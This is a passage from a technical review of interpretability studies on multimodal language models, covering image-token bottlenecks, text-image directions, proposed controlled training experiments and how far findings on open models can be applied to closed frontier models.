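| BAGEL | Qwen2.5-7B | parent | navigation −5.3, $D$ ≈ 0 |

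They conclude that training introduced the mechanism in Chameleon and strengthened an existing one in Qwen. The Qwen result is informative because the multimodal model's parent, Qwen2.5-7B, learned from text alone. Removing a direction that separates text from images still impairs the parent's spatial reasoning more than its performance on the controls. Such a direction can therefore matter to a model that has never processed an image, so the Chameleon result also calls for caution.

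The Chameleon result is much weaker evidence, because LLaMA-7B is not Chameleon's parent and a direction has no fixed meaning across separately trained networks. Suppose we fold the normalisation's scale factors into the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream, then rotate every residual-stream vector $h$ to $Rh$ and adjust those matrices to match. The network gives exactly the same outputs, but the direction that was $v$ is now $Rv$. Nothing makes two separate training runs arrive at the same rotation. Unrelated directions in a space this large are almost at right angles, so even if LLaMA-7B had a corresponding direction, its cosine similarity with Chameleon's $v$ would be close to zero.

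Zhang and colleagues' own figures fit this explanation. In LLaMA-7B, the effect on every task was comparable to that of random directions. In their appendix, they call transfer between families "null by default rather than informative", but they don't apply this to LLaMA-7B.

Lee and colleagues' work shows how different separately trained models can be. To initialize their projector, they fitted a linear map plus a constant shift from Kimi's token embeddings to those of several Qwen3 models, using about 95,000 shared tokens. Even this map left a relative squared error of 0.77 to 0.89 on held-out tokens. Zhang and colleagues transferred their direction without any map.

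### When a poor estimate hides an effect

Another result in the same study further weakens the evidence from the LLaMA test. In Chameleon-34B, removing the embedding-table direction had almost no effect on either task. Zhang and colleagues then estimated a direction for each layer from hidden states on sequences of 16 random image codes. This also failed in all 19 combinations of layers and strengths. At first they concluded that the larger model had separated spatial reasoning from the difference between text and images.

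They withdrew that conclusion after estimating the direction more realistically. They passed 50 photographs through Chameleon's tokenizer, placed each set of 1,024 codes in a full sequence with text, and averaged the resulting hidden states. Removing this direction in layers 12 to 23 lowered navigation accuracy from 57.6% to 24.0% and left accuracy on logical expressions at about 55%, giving a $D$ of 33.2. Random-pixel pictures passed through the tokenizer also produced a working direction, although $D$ was only 12.0 in those layers. The failure therefore seems to have come from skipping the model's normal input path, rather than only from using unrealistic pictures.

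The test on LLaMA-7B used the embedding-table direction from Chameleon-7B. If that kind of estimate can miss an effect in the larger Chameleon model, a null result in LLaMA-7B, an unrelated model, is not evidence that it lacks the mechanism.

Estimates of the text-image direction also differ within one model. In Chameleon-7B, the direction estimated from photographs and the one estimated from the embedding table have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 at layer 5, yet removing either selectively harms navigation. Chameleon-7B therefore has no single text-image direction to trace back to image training. In Emu3, removing the embedding-table direction had no meaningful effect, but removing directions estimated from hidden states on random codes had an effect in both the first eight layers and the last eight. When Zhang and colleagues used photographs instead of random codes, only the effect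 in the first eight layers remained.

### Better controls for early-fusion models

Researchers can instead find a direction separately in each model, so that the models' coordinates need not match. LLaMA-7B has no image vectors to average, but both models can run the text tasks. In Chameleon-34B, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the average vector for logical expressions from the average for navigation, and removing the resulting direction gave a $D$ of 16.7. Repeating this in LLaMA-7B would show whether a text-only model has a similar weakness.

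Such a direction would need better validation first. On five tasks not used to construct it, $D$ was still 6.3, but almost all of that came from higher scores on the two controls. Scores on the three spatial tasks changed by an average of only −0.3 points.

Liquid allows a more direct comparison because it uses Chameleon's image codes and has a true text-only parent, Gemma 7B. Zhang and colleagues found that removing a direction from Liquid's layer 27 gave a $D$ of 21.6, but their transfer experiments didn't include Gemma 7B. Estimating Liquid's direction from photographs and removing it from both models would test whether training on image codes introduced the effect, provided the researchers also count the valid answers. This would not show how Chameleon's own mechanism arose, because Chameleon never had a text-only stage.

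## Working out which design choice causes the difference

Unlike adapter-based models, Chameleon had no text-only training stage, learned to produce images, and receives images as codes for small patches. Any of these differences could explain why image information reaches the text through [EOI] in Chameleon but through many positions in LLaVA-OneVision.

### Three proposed causes

Serra and colleagues hypothesise that three factors act together:

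1. Image output. A model that has to predict image codes as well as words may keep the two kinds of vector apart.
2. Training from scratch. A model that learns from images and text together can develop separate directions for each. A model that began as a language model keeps an arrangement suited to text, and its image vectors adapt to it.
3. Local image input. VQ-GAN codes describe the look of small patches, which is further from the meaning of a word than the output of a text-aligned encoder.

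All three would widen the gap between image and text vectors. With a wide gap, attention heads must translate image information before the text can use it, but they could do that at each of the 1,024 image positions. Something other than the gap must therefore explain why the information gathers in one place.

The causal mask may explain why Chameleon's summary of an image forms at the end of the image's tokens, although Serra and colleagues don't make this argument. The transformer has to combine local codes to recognise an animal, and only the last image position and those after it can attend to all of them. The training loss may explain why the summary forms at [EOI] instead of one position earlier. At the last image position, the model only has to predict [EOI], which doesn't depend on what the picture shows. At [EOI], it may have to predict the first word of a caption, so it needs to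 have gathered the relevant information by then. Later text positions can attend to this summary instead of combining the codes again.

This makes a bottleneck likely but not inevitable, because text positions also come after the whole picture and could combine the codes. If this argument is right, the bottleneck should weaken when image positions can attend to one another in both directions, even with the same local input, because each position could then gather a summary of the picture. The gap between image and text vectors gives no reason to expect that change.

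### What the tested models rule out

Janus and VILA-U both generate images, yet blocking [EOI] barely changes their scores, so generating images is not enough to cause a bottleneck. VILA-U is the better counterexample because it predicts the same kind of codes that it receives, whereas photographs enter Janus as SigLIP vectors, with no codes to predict. Both models started from a language model and use text-aligned image features, so they don't show which of these two other factors matters.

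| Image output | From scratch | Local input | Bottleneck at [EOI] | Untested candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Chameleon: strong; Emu3: partial | |
| yes | yes | no | empty | none identified |
| yes | no | yes | empty | Liquid |
| yes | no | no | Janus, VILA-U: none | BAGEL |
| no | yes | yes | empty | raw-patch models |
| no | yes | no | empty | Gemma 3 |
| no | no | yes | empty | raw-patch models |
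| no | no | no | LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral: none | |

Only three of the eight combinations have an [EOI] result, and in those three, training from scratch and local input are either both present or both absent. If a bottleneck appears whenever a model has every factor in some set, there are seven possible sets, and the results rule out only image output alone. Training from scratch or local input could be enough by itself, or the bottleneck could require two of the factors or all three.

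The table also doesn't show differences of degree. Emu3 has all three factors but a weaker bottleneck than Chameleon, so something besides these factors must also affect the bottleneck's strength. Possible causes include Emu3's finer codes, the order of captions and pictures in its training, and the extra fine-tuning that Serra and colleagues gave it.

Gemma 3 has public weights and was trained on images from the start, but it has neither of the other two factors. A bottleneck at the first token after its images would show that training on images from the start is enough to produce one. Finding no bottleneck would be less informative, because Gemma 3's image positions attend to one another in both directions, which could prevent a bottleneck however the model was trained.

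### Liquid and the effect of training history

Liquid uses Chameleon's image codes but starts from a text-only model, so it could be used to separate the effect of training history from that of the type of image code. In *Liquid*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) added the codes to Gemma 7B's vocabulary of 256,000 entries and left the rest of the architecture unchanged. They then continued training on 30 million text passages and 30 million image-text pairs, with the usual next-token loss. (This Wu group is not the one that estimated how much information LLaVA's image vectors hold.)

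Liquid has an end-of-image token ([EOI]), and its developers released the code and models. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an [EOI] test on it. If Liquid has a bottleneck, a model doesn't need to be trained from scratch to develop one. The contrast with VILA-U, which also began as a language model and predicts image codes, would then point to local input as the cause. If Liquid has no bottleneck, local input is not enough to produce one, even combined with image output.

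A negative result would be harder to interpret, however, because the text came before the picture in 80% of Liquid's image-text pairs, and the token after [EOI] then only marked the end of the sequence. A summary of the image at [EOI] would therefore have been much less useful in training Liquid than it may have been in training Chameleon. A researcher could fine-tune Liquid on more pictures followed by captions and check whether a bottleneck appears.

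Wu and colleagues also built a version with UniTok, a tokenizer whose training aligned images with text. This version scored 76.8 on VQAv2, against 68.0 for standard Liquid, even though its images were 256 pixels wide instead of 512. But it started from LLaMA-2-7B instead of Gemma 7B, so the tokenizer may not account for the whole gain. Training a model with each tokenizer from the same parent at the same resolution, then running the [EOI] test on both, would show whether the tokenizer also changes the route that image information takes.

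One existing comparison is tentative evidence that training history matters. Zhang and colleagues found that removing a text-image direction had its strongest selective effect at layer 5 in Chameleon-7B but at layer 27 in Liquid, although the two models share a tokenizer. However, Liquid uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output scores, so removing a direction at such a late layer may directly change word scores. The difference in layers therefore may not reflect a difference in how the models process images.

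### Early and late fusion on the same data

Training small models for the purpose would avoid the accidental pairings of design choices found among public models. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models of various sizes and designs. Their early-fusion models take in raw image patches through a single linear layer. Their late-fusion models add a vision encoder with CLIP's architecture but random initial weights.

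Early-fusion and late-fusion models trained from scratch on the same data with the same amount of computation reached about the same loss. After fine-tuning at 1.5 billion parameters, the early-fusion model averaged 47.6 on five question-answering benchmarks and the late-fusion model averaged 46.8. This pair would suit an [EOI] test, since a difference in ability is unlikely to explain any difference in routing. The paper's main text does not announce a release of the weights, but another team could closely replicate the training because the private image-caption dataset made up only 6.75% of the mixture.

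Shukor and colleagues also compared training from scratch with starting from DCLM-1B, a text-only model trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. The models trained from scratch caught up on captions after fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens, but might need up to a trillion to catch up on text and on documents containing pictures. Testing [EOI] in one model of each kind would isolate the effect of training history, provided that both models had reached similar accuracy.

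Even the early-fusion models here differ from Chameleon in that they produce only text and their image positions attend to one another in both directions. They take local input and are trained from scratch, but their mask lets every image position gather a summary. If they still had a bottleneck, the causal mask could not be its main cause.

Some of the models also contained eight expert networks in each layer, and a learned router chose one for each token. In the first and last layers, many experts processed mostly images or mostly text. These models had no loss on images, so a model can develop partly separate processing for the two without learning to predict images. This is only indirect evidence about the gap between image and text vectors, because the router can send two vectors to different experts even when they point in similar directions.

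Shukor and colleagues cite early-fusion models released earlier by Bavishi and colleagues and by Diao and colleagues. These models could fill different text-only rows of the table, depending on whether they began as language models.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) provides a template for varying the image encoder. It uses controlled experiments to study how learning one ability affects the others in models that learn language, image understanding and image generation together. It repeats these experiments with three kinds of image input: RAE features (from an autoencoder built on a pretrained encoder), raw pixels, and a combination of CLIP and a VAE. It also uses synthetic data from which particular concepts can be removed. The trends were the same for all three image inputs. Adding an [EOI] test to such a series would show whether the routing is equally insensitive to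 the encoder.

### Removing the bottleneck by fine-tuning

Brief fine-tuning can make a model much less dependent on [EOI]. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples, half from LLaVA's instruction data and half from VQAv2, while preventing text positions from attending to [EOI]. They used LoRA and made one pass over the data in batches of 128, or about 117 training steps.

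The evaluation tracked performance on 2,000 test examples from MS-COCO and VQAv2. At first, blocking [EOI] caused a large drop in performance. During the masked fine-tuning, the score with [EOI] blocked rose until it approached the score with all positions visible, which stayed roughly constant. Ordinary fine-tuning did not close the gap, so training on the tasks alone doesn't explain the recovery.

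Serra and colleagues call the bottleneck a "structural consequence" of training an image-generating model on low-level image codes. But the fine-tuned models can answer without [EOI], even though they have the same tokenizer, pretraining history and causal mask. These features therefore don't force a model to depend on one position. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that pretraining under these conditions may favour a bottleneck, and that ordinary fine-tuning creates no pressure to remove it.

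It is also unclear where the information goes after masked fine-tuning. Serra and colleagues describe the new exchange as more distributed, but they don't report blocking individual positions in the fine-tuned models. In Chameleon-7B, the bottleneck may have moved back by one position, to the last image position. Blocking that position would show whether it has.

The fine-tuned models may also still use [EOI] when it is available. Masked fine-tuning may only have created a fallback, like the one Salazar and colleagues found in Qwen3-VL. Patching [EOI] between two photographs in the fine-tuned model would test this. If [EOI] remains the normal route, the answer should still match the photograph that the patch came from.

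### Two image paths in one model

BAGEL and Janus-Pro each have an understanding path and a generation path within a single network, so comparing the two paths rules out differences in the language model's training history. The understanding path feeds photographs to the language model as continuous vectors, while the generation path uses VAE features in BAGEL and discrete codes in Janus-Pro. Zhang and colleagues estimated a text-image direction for each path and removed it from late layers while the model answered text-only questions. They measured $D$, which is positive when accuracy falls more on spatial tasks than on logical controls.

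In BAGEL, removing the generation path's direction gave a $D$ of 16.8 points. Removing the understanding path's direction gave −10.9, which means it harmed the controls more than the spatial tasks, but this result was not statistically significant. In Janus-Pro, removing the generation path's direction lowered accuracy by 28.7 points on navigation and 7.3 on logical expressions. Zhang and colleagues also removed up to 32 directions at once from each of BAGEL's paths. This harmed the controls at least as much as the spatial tasks, so only the single direction from the generation path had a selective effect.

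Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning to generate images seems to compress spatial information into one direction. But the two paths differ in both encoder and purpose, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of generating images from the effect of the encoder. The researchers consider the encoders an unlikely explanation on their own because both paths feed the same late layers. This argument is weak because the same layers can receive very different information from SigLIP and from a VAE. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that only controlled training experiments can show whether generation causes the compression.

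The failure to find a selective direction in Janus-Pro's understanding path is also uninformative, because the average image vector there starts out about ten times as long as the average text vector, and the estimated direction mostly reflects that difference in length. In BAGEL, removing the generation path's direction also lowered accuracy by 53.6 points on GSM8K (math word problems) and by 25.2 points on LogiQA (logical reasoning), so $D$ overstates how selective the direction's effect is.

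These experiments also used no images, so they don't measure how image information reaches an answer. A model can use a single direction at hundreds of positions, so the results are compatible with both a bottleneck at [EOI] and information spread over the whole image.

### A decisive experiment

To separate the three factors, a team could train one small model for each row of the table and keep everything else the same. Each factor would need its own contrast:

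- For image output, the team would keep or drop the loss on image codes.
- For training history, it would start from random weights or from a text-only model with the same architecture.
- For image input, it would use either a reconstruction tokenizer or a text-aligned one, with the same codebook size and number of codes per picture.

All eight models should use the same causal mask, and the same share of their pictures should come before the text. Training history is the hardest factor to match, because a model built from a text-only model has either had more training in total or seen fewer pictures than one trained from scratch. Testing both a version with more total training and a version with fewer pictures would show whether this affects the result.

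The size of the bottleneck can then be measured with $r$, the share of the image's contribution that survives a block:

$$G = r_{\text{image positions blocked}} - r_{\text{EOI blocked}}$$

$G$ is 1 if the text depends entirely on [EOI] and −1 if it depends entirely on the image positions. Assuming a model without image information would score zero on captions, the published MS-COCO results give 0.48 for Chameleon-7B, 0.33 for Emu3 and −0.98 for LLaVA-OneVision. A value near zero could mean that each route is enough alone or that the model needs both, so the team should report both terms of $G$. Patching [EOI] between two real photographs would test which route the model normally uses.

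A ninth model could test the effect of the causal mask. It would train from scratch on local codes, with image positions that attend to one another in both directions. It could not include a loss on image codes, because each position could attend to the next code and copy it. It should therefore be compared with the model trained from scratch on local codes with a causal mask and no image loss.

Shukor and colleagues estimate training computation as $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens takes about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ operations. At $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, a plausible rate for an H100 GPU, that is about 1,900 GPU-hours, or 17,000 for all nine models. Repeating each run with a different random seed would double the GPU-hours, but without repeats the team could not tell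 a design effect from chance variation.

The smallest model with a known bottleneck has 7 billion parameters, so the effect might not appear at 1.5 billion. The team should therefore begin with the model that has all three factors and run the [EOI] test on checkpoints saved during training. If no bottleneck forms, the other models would be uninformative at that size. If one forms, the checkpoints would show whether it appears before or after image and text vectors separate.

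## Judging whether a finding applies to a closed frontier model

Outside researchers cannot block attention or patch activations in a model they can use only through an API. Any claim about how GPT-6 or Gemini 4 processes a photograph is therefore an inference from open models, and its strength depends on how closely the designs match. The developers of closed models disclose only part of the information needed to judge how close the match is.

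### What the laboratories disclose

OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists text and images as inputs and text as the only output. Text-only output doesn't show whether the model learned to predict images, since Meta's public version of Chameleon also returns only text, although its training included image prediction. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data filtering and reinforcement learning but not how images enter the network. The card's vision section reports safety tests on requests that combine text and images.

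Anthropic's vision guide gives one useful detail about Claude, which processes images in patches of 28 × 28 pixels. An image of width $w$ and height $h$ costs

$$\lceil w/28 \rceil \times \lceil h/28 \rceil$$

Anthropic counts each 28 × 28-pixel patch of an image as one "visual token", so a 512 × 512 picture counts as 361 tokens (a 19 × 19 grid), compared with Chameleon's 1,024 image positions. If Anthropic bills one token per position, the formula gives the number of image positions but not their format. An encoder with 14-pixel patches that merges each 2 × 2 block would produce this grid, and so would a tokenizer that assigns one code to every 28 × 28 patch.

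The guide's examples use Claude Opus 5.5, so Anthropic evidently keeps the guide up to date. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists text and images as inputs and text as output for Claude Opus 5. According to Roboflow's third-party page *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic has not disclosed that model's architecture or the composition of its training data. Roboflow's statement may not cover Anthropic's current Fable model, a later version described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

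Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes the whole Gemini series as natively multimodal. Gemini 4 Argon came later and has its own card, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists as updated on 13 October 2026. The Gemini grades below are based only on the assumption that the series description still holds, so researchers should check the newer card for an image format before using them.

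Muse Spark is no longer entirely closed. Meta introduced it in April 2026 as a closed alternative to its open Llama models (*Life After Llama*), and Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* calls it natively multimodal. On 15 October, Meta released the weights of a version with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Researchers can therefore determine this version's image path from its code and weights instead of guessing.

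The open version of Muse Spark differs slightly from the one Meta serves. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that Meta gave the open version extra safety training, though PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) treats the two as one model. Arab 48 also reports that the model accepts text, images, audio and video but produces only text, and that Meta's stronger Muse Wonder models remain available only through its API.

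### Native training does not imply discrete codes

The phrase "natively multimodal" does not establish how a model represents images. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a family of Google's open models that has two kinds of image input. Most Gemma 4 models use a vision encoder. The 12-billion-parameter model has none and, according to Hugging Face's *Gemma 4 31B*, projects raw image patches into the language model's embedding space through linear layers. Neither method converts images into codes from a fixed vocabulary.

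Earlier announcements were ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024 as one network trained end to end on text, images and audio. It later called GPT-4o's image generator autoregressive, meaning it produces an image piece by piece, but the pieces could be codes or continuous vectors. Google's December 2023 report on the first Gemini models described joint training on several kinds of data and image output through discrete tokens. For image input, Google cited its earlier encoder-based models, such as Flamingo and PaLI, as inspiration.

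Llama 4 is the clearest example of why researchers can't infer how a model encodes images from the label "early fusion" alone. When Meta announced the models in April 2025, it called them natively multimodal and said they used early fusion, but it also described a vision encoder based on MetaCLIP, a relative of CLIP. A researcher who took "early fusion" to mean Chameleon's design would have started the circuit from discrete image codes that Llama 4 didn't have.

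### What laboratories have found in their own models

A lab's own interpretability results can partly make up for missing design details. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations for text alone and found that some features also responded to images. The best-known example, cited by Rajaram and colleagues, is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. At least some image vectors in that model must therefore have components along directions the model also uses for text.

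A text dictionary's features can respond to image vectors even if the image and text vectors aren't similar overall. A feature responds whenever a vector extends far enough along one direction, so most of an image vector could still lie in directions that the dictionary doesn't describe. Comparing the reconstruction error at image positions with the error at text positions would show how much of each image vector the dictionary captures.

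A feature that responds to images may also be ineffective for changing how the model interprets an image. Rajaram and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-NeXT with pairs of ImageNet classes. They built one set of steering vectors from the rows of the output matrix for the class names and another from the language model's activations on those names. Adding either kind at the image positions worked no better than adding random vectors, but vectors built from images did work. When the team steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. For Claude, the comparable test would be to activate the bridge feature only at the image positions of an unrelated photograph.

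Anthropic's researchers fitted the Jacobian lens on text prompts in the July 2026 global-workspace paper, so the lens needs a separate check before anyone relies on it at Claude's image positions. The image readings discussed earlier come from other groups, which refitted the lens for GLM-5.2 and Qwen3-VL.

In 2021, Goh and colleagues found neurons in CLIP, OpenAI's image encoder, that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and written words. This shows that an encoder can form such concepts before any language model is involved, but it gives little evidence about how GPT-6 uses them to produce an answer. No comparable study of the image features inside GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Muse Spark appears to be public.

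### A procedure for grading the inference

The inference has four steps:

1. State the finding precisely, with its task and measure. "Blocking [EOI] lowers Chameleon-7B's captioning score by 92%" is easier to assess than "[EOI] is important".
2. List the design properties that the finding may depend on, by comparing the open models where it held with those where it failed.
3. Mark each property of the target model as disclosed, unknown or merely likely.
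4. Grade the inference and name any assumption it needs.

Four grades are enough to classify inferences about a closed model. An inference is *direct* if someone has run the test on the target model. It is *supported* if the finding held in every tested open model that fits what we know about the target, and those models differ in the properties we don't know. It is *conditional* if the finding held in only some of these models, or if they all share a property that the target may lack. It is *unsupported* if the finding held in none of them.

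Probabilities make the effect of an undisclosed design easier to see. If $d$ stands for a possible design of the target and $F$ for the finding, then

$$P(F) = \sum_d P(d \mid \text{disclosures}) \, P(F \mid d)$$

Suppose a researcher thinks a closed model has a 30% chance of using Chameleon's design and a 70% chance of using LLaVA's, and that a bottleneck has a 90% chance of appearing in the first design and a 5% chance in the second. The probability that the closed model has the bottleneck is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 31%. If further experiments on Chameleon raised the 90% to 100%, this probability would rise only to about 34%. If the developer disclosed the design, it would change to 90% or 5%.

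The table gives the evidence for the second step in three cases.

| Finding | Open models that show it | Open models that do not | Important gap in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image information passes through one token | Chameleon; partly Emu3 | LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus, VILA-U | native models with continuous image input |
| Image vectors merge with text vectors over depth | LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus, VILA-U, GLM-5.2 with a projector | Chameleon, Emu3 | native models with continuous image input |
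| Image and text versions of a task use largely different components | Qwen2-VL, Pixtral, Gemma 3 | none | models that receive images as codes |

### First case: one token carries the image

For GPT-6 Astra and the Claude 5 models, this inference depends on assumptions about their design and training. The two model families that show the bottleneck both use local image codes, were trained from scratch and can output images, and we can't tell from the open models which of these factors are responsible. Predicting a bottleneck in GPT-6 Astra therefore requires assuming that it has all three, and OpenAI confirms none of them in its training section.

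The inference is also conditional for Gemini 4, although the series description makes it likely that the model was trained on images and text together from the start. Serra and colleagues did not test native models that take continuous image input or generate images by diffusion, so their results don't cover Gemini 4's design if it does either.

Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by blocking the first token after the image in two Gemma 4 models, the 12-billion-parameter model, which takes in raw patches, and the 31-billion-parameter model, which has an encoder. If both had a bottleneck at that token, it would be more plausible that Gemini has one too. If neither did, the researchers would need to check the attention mask, because bidirectional attention between image positions might prevent a bottleneck.

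Testing a closed model's behaviour through its API can't settle whether it passes image information through a single position. Even a correct transcription of a page of text doesn't rule this out. One residual-stream vector in Chameleon-7B has 4,096 numbers, which take up 8,192 bytes at 16 bits each, and a page of 3,000 plain characters needs only about 3,000 bytes. A model can probably store much less than 8,192 bytes reliably in such a vector, but nobody knows the limit well enough to say that a page wouldn't fit.

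### Second case: image vectors merge with text vectors

Every model in the table that shows merging began as a text-only language model. Their image formats differ, since VILA-U receives codes and the others receive continuous vectors. Knowing whether a closed model had a text-only stage would therefore help more in judging whether the merging finding applies to it than knowing whether it uses codes.

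OpenAI and Anthropic disclose no such stage for their current models, so the inference is conditional for both. For Claude, the 2024 result also gives direct evidence for a weaker claim, that an earlier Claude model shared some features between text and images. It doesn't show that similarity rises with depth or that Anthropic built the Claude 5 models the same way.

If Google trained Gemini 4 on images from the start, the claim that it merges image and text representations is unsupported. Chameleon and Emu3 are the only models with that training history that have been tested for merging, and neither showed it. These results are not good evidence against merging in Gemini, however, because both models also receive and predict image codes. Gemma 3 trained on images from the start but uses SigLIP, so measuring the cosine between its image and text vectors would test the effect of training history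 without the image codes.

A claim of merging should also name its statistic, because GLM-5.2's 0.91 compares averages, and its individual image and text vectors remain largely separable.

### Third case: pictures and text use different components

Of the three findings, this one transfers best. It held in all three models tested, including two that began as text-only models and one, Gemma 3, that was trained on images from the start. A closed model's undisclosed training history is therefore less of a problem. However, all three models have a vision encoder, so the inference still depends on the single assumption that the closed model has one too.

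In a model without an encoder, the finding most likely to change is the near-complete separation between the components that process an image and those that process its text equivalent. Such a model takes in image codes or raw patches, so its language model has to do more of the recognition, which might make the separation greater.

The finding also applies to only part of what a reasoning model does. Nikankin and colleagues studied immediate answers, but OpenAI trains its reasoning models to write a long chain of thought first. Once GPT-6 Astra has written "there are five dots", it can do the remaining arithmetic from that text, possibly with the same components it uses for a text question. A prediction about GPT-6 should therefore cover only the steps before it puts the relevant visual facts into words.

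### What changes with size

Researchers have found some patterns in models close to frontier size. Lee and colleagues found that the cosine between average image and text vectors rises in a 743-billion-parameter model, so a language model's large size alone doesn't prevent this kind of merging. They also fitted a projector to the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Ultra, which scored 56.9% on MMMU-Pro, almost the same as GLM-5.2's 56.8%. Repeating the cosine measurement on Nemotron-3-Ultra would test the pattern in a second large model.

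Lee and colleagues' system pairs GLM-5.2 with a projector and keeps GLM-5.2's weights frozen, unlike most current vision-language models. It handles several images poorly. On eight tasks that require comparing images, it scored 39.6%, only 1.8 points more than without the images, and 44.5% of its responses contained no answer that the scoring program could read. Claude accepts requests with more than 20 images. If Claude has a mechanism for comparing them, this system would be a poor place to look for it.

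The evidence on the [EOI] bottleneck covers a smaller range, with two models from one family that use the same image codes and differ fivefold in size. In both Chameleon-7B and Chameleon-34B, patching [EOI] changes the animal's name in about 90% of cases. Whether Chameleon-34B is small compared with a frontier model depends on whether we count total parameters or only those used for each token. Muse Spark Open has 24 times as many parameters in total, but it uses only 42 billion for each token.

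The existence of a mechanism transfers to other models better than its exact layer does. Zhang and colleagues removed text-image directions during text-only reasoning and found the strongest selective effect at layer 5 of 32 in Chameleon-7B. In the larger Chameleon, the effect appeared in the middle and final layers. They conclude that the mechanism moves deeper with scale. For their main results, however, they estimated the direction from the embedding table in the smaller model and from photographs in the larger, which could explain some of the shift. Scanning every layer of both models with photograph-based directions would be a fairer comparison.

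The same study found a different change in Qwen3-VL. Removing the direction had an effect across a range of about 4 layers in the smallest version and about 11 in the largest. At 32 billion parameters, the effect also extended beyond spatial reasoning to matching objects with visual attributes. Zhang and colleagues regard these changes as specific to each family. A layer number from an open model therefore doesn't indicate where to intervene in GPT-6, even if GPT-6 has the same mechanism.

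### How far adapter-based models remain a guide

There is good reason to keep studying models with encoders, which include most of the Gemma 4 family and Qwen3-VL. Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer* also describes a 2-billion-parameter image encoder in Meta's smaller open model. Results from LLaVA may apply to these models even if GPT-6 uses image codes. Muse Glimmer's encoder also makes it more likely that Muse Spark has one, though two models from the same company may differ in design.

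Some results also don't follow the division between the two designs. Zhang and colleagues found an early effect in both Chameleon-7B and the encoder-based Qwen3-VL, but a late one in Liquid, which shares Chameleon's tokenizer. The image format alone evidently doesn't determine where such a mechanism appears.

Training on images from the start may produce mechanisms that never develop in a model adapted from a text-only one. Chameleon's bottleneck and Gemma 3's small loss when recalling facts from pictures are possible examples, but neither result isolates native training as the cause. Adapter-based models are therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about closed models, but failing to find a mechanism in LLaVA is poor evidence that a native model lacks it.

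Muse Spark Open is now a better test than another small LLaVA model. Its weights occupy about 1.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so this requires a large server, but attention knockout needs only forward passes. The most informative first experiments would be to block the token after an image and to measure the similarity of image and text vectors at each layer. The results would be direct evidence about the open model and a much closer guide to Muse Wonder than current evidence from Chameleon or LLaVA.

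### What a laboratory could publish without its weights

A company could resolve many of the conditional grades by publishing a short design statement. It would need to disclose whether photographs enter as codes or continuous vectors, how it trained any encoder, whether the language model had a text-only stage, whether the loss ever covered image positions, and whether image positions can attend to later ones. It would not need to disclose the number of parameters or the training data.

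To test whether the bottleneck finding applies, the laboratory could publish the model's scores on a public captioning set under five conditions: intact, without the image, with [EOI] blocked, with the image positions blocked, and with both routes blocked. Patching [EOI] between pairs of real photographs would show which route the model normally uses. If the model has no [EOI], the laboratory should test the first few positions after the image.

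The second case needs both cosine statistics, with depth given as a percentage to keep the number of layers private. The third needs the overlap between image and text circuits and the result of swapping their components, both measured on the published versions of Nikankin and colleagues' tasks.

Outsiders would also need a reason to trust the numbers. The laboratory could release its test code and run it on Chameleon-7B and LLaVA-OneVision, where anyone can check that it reproduces the known results. An outside evaluator could then run the same code on the closed model at the laboratory and publish the scores.
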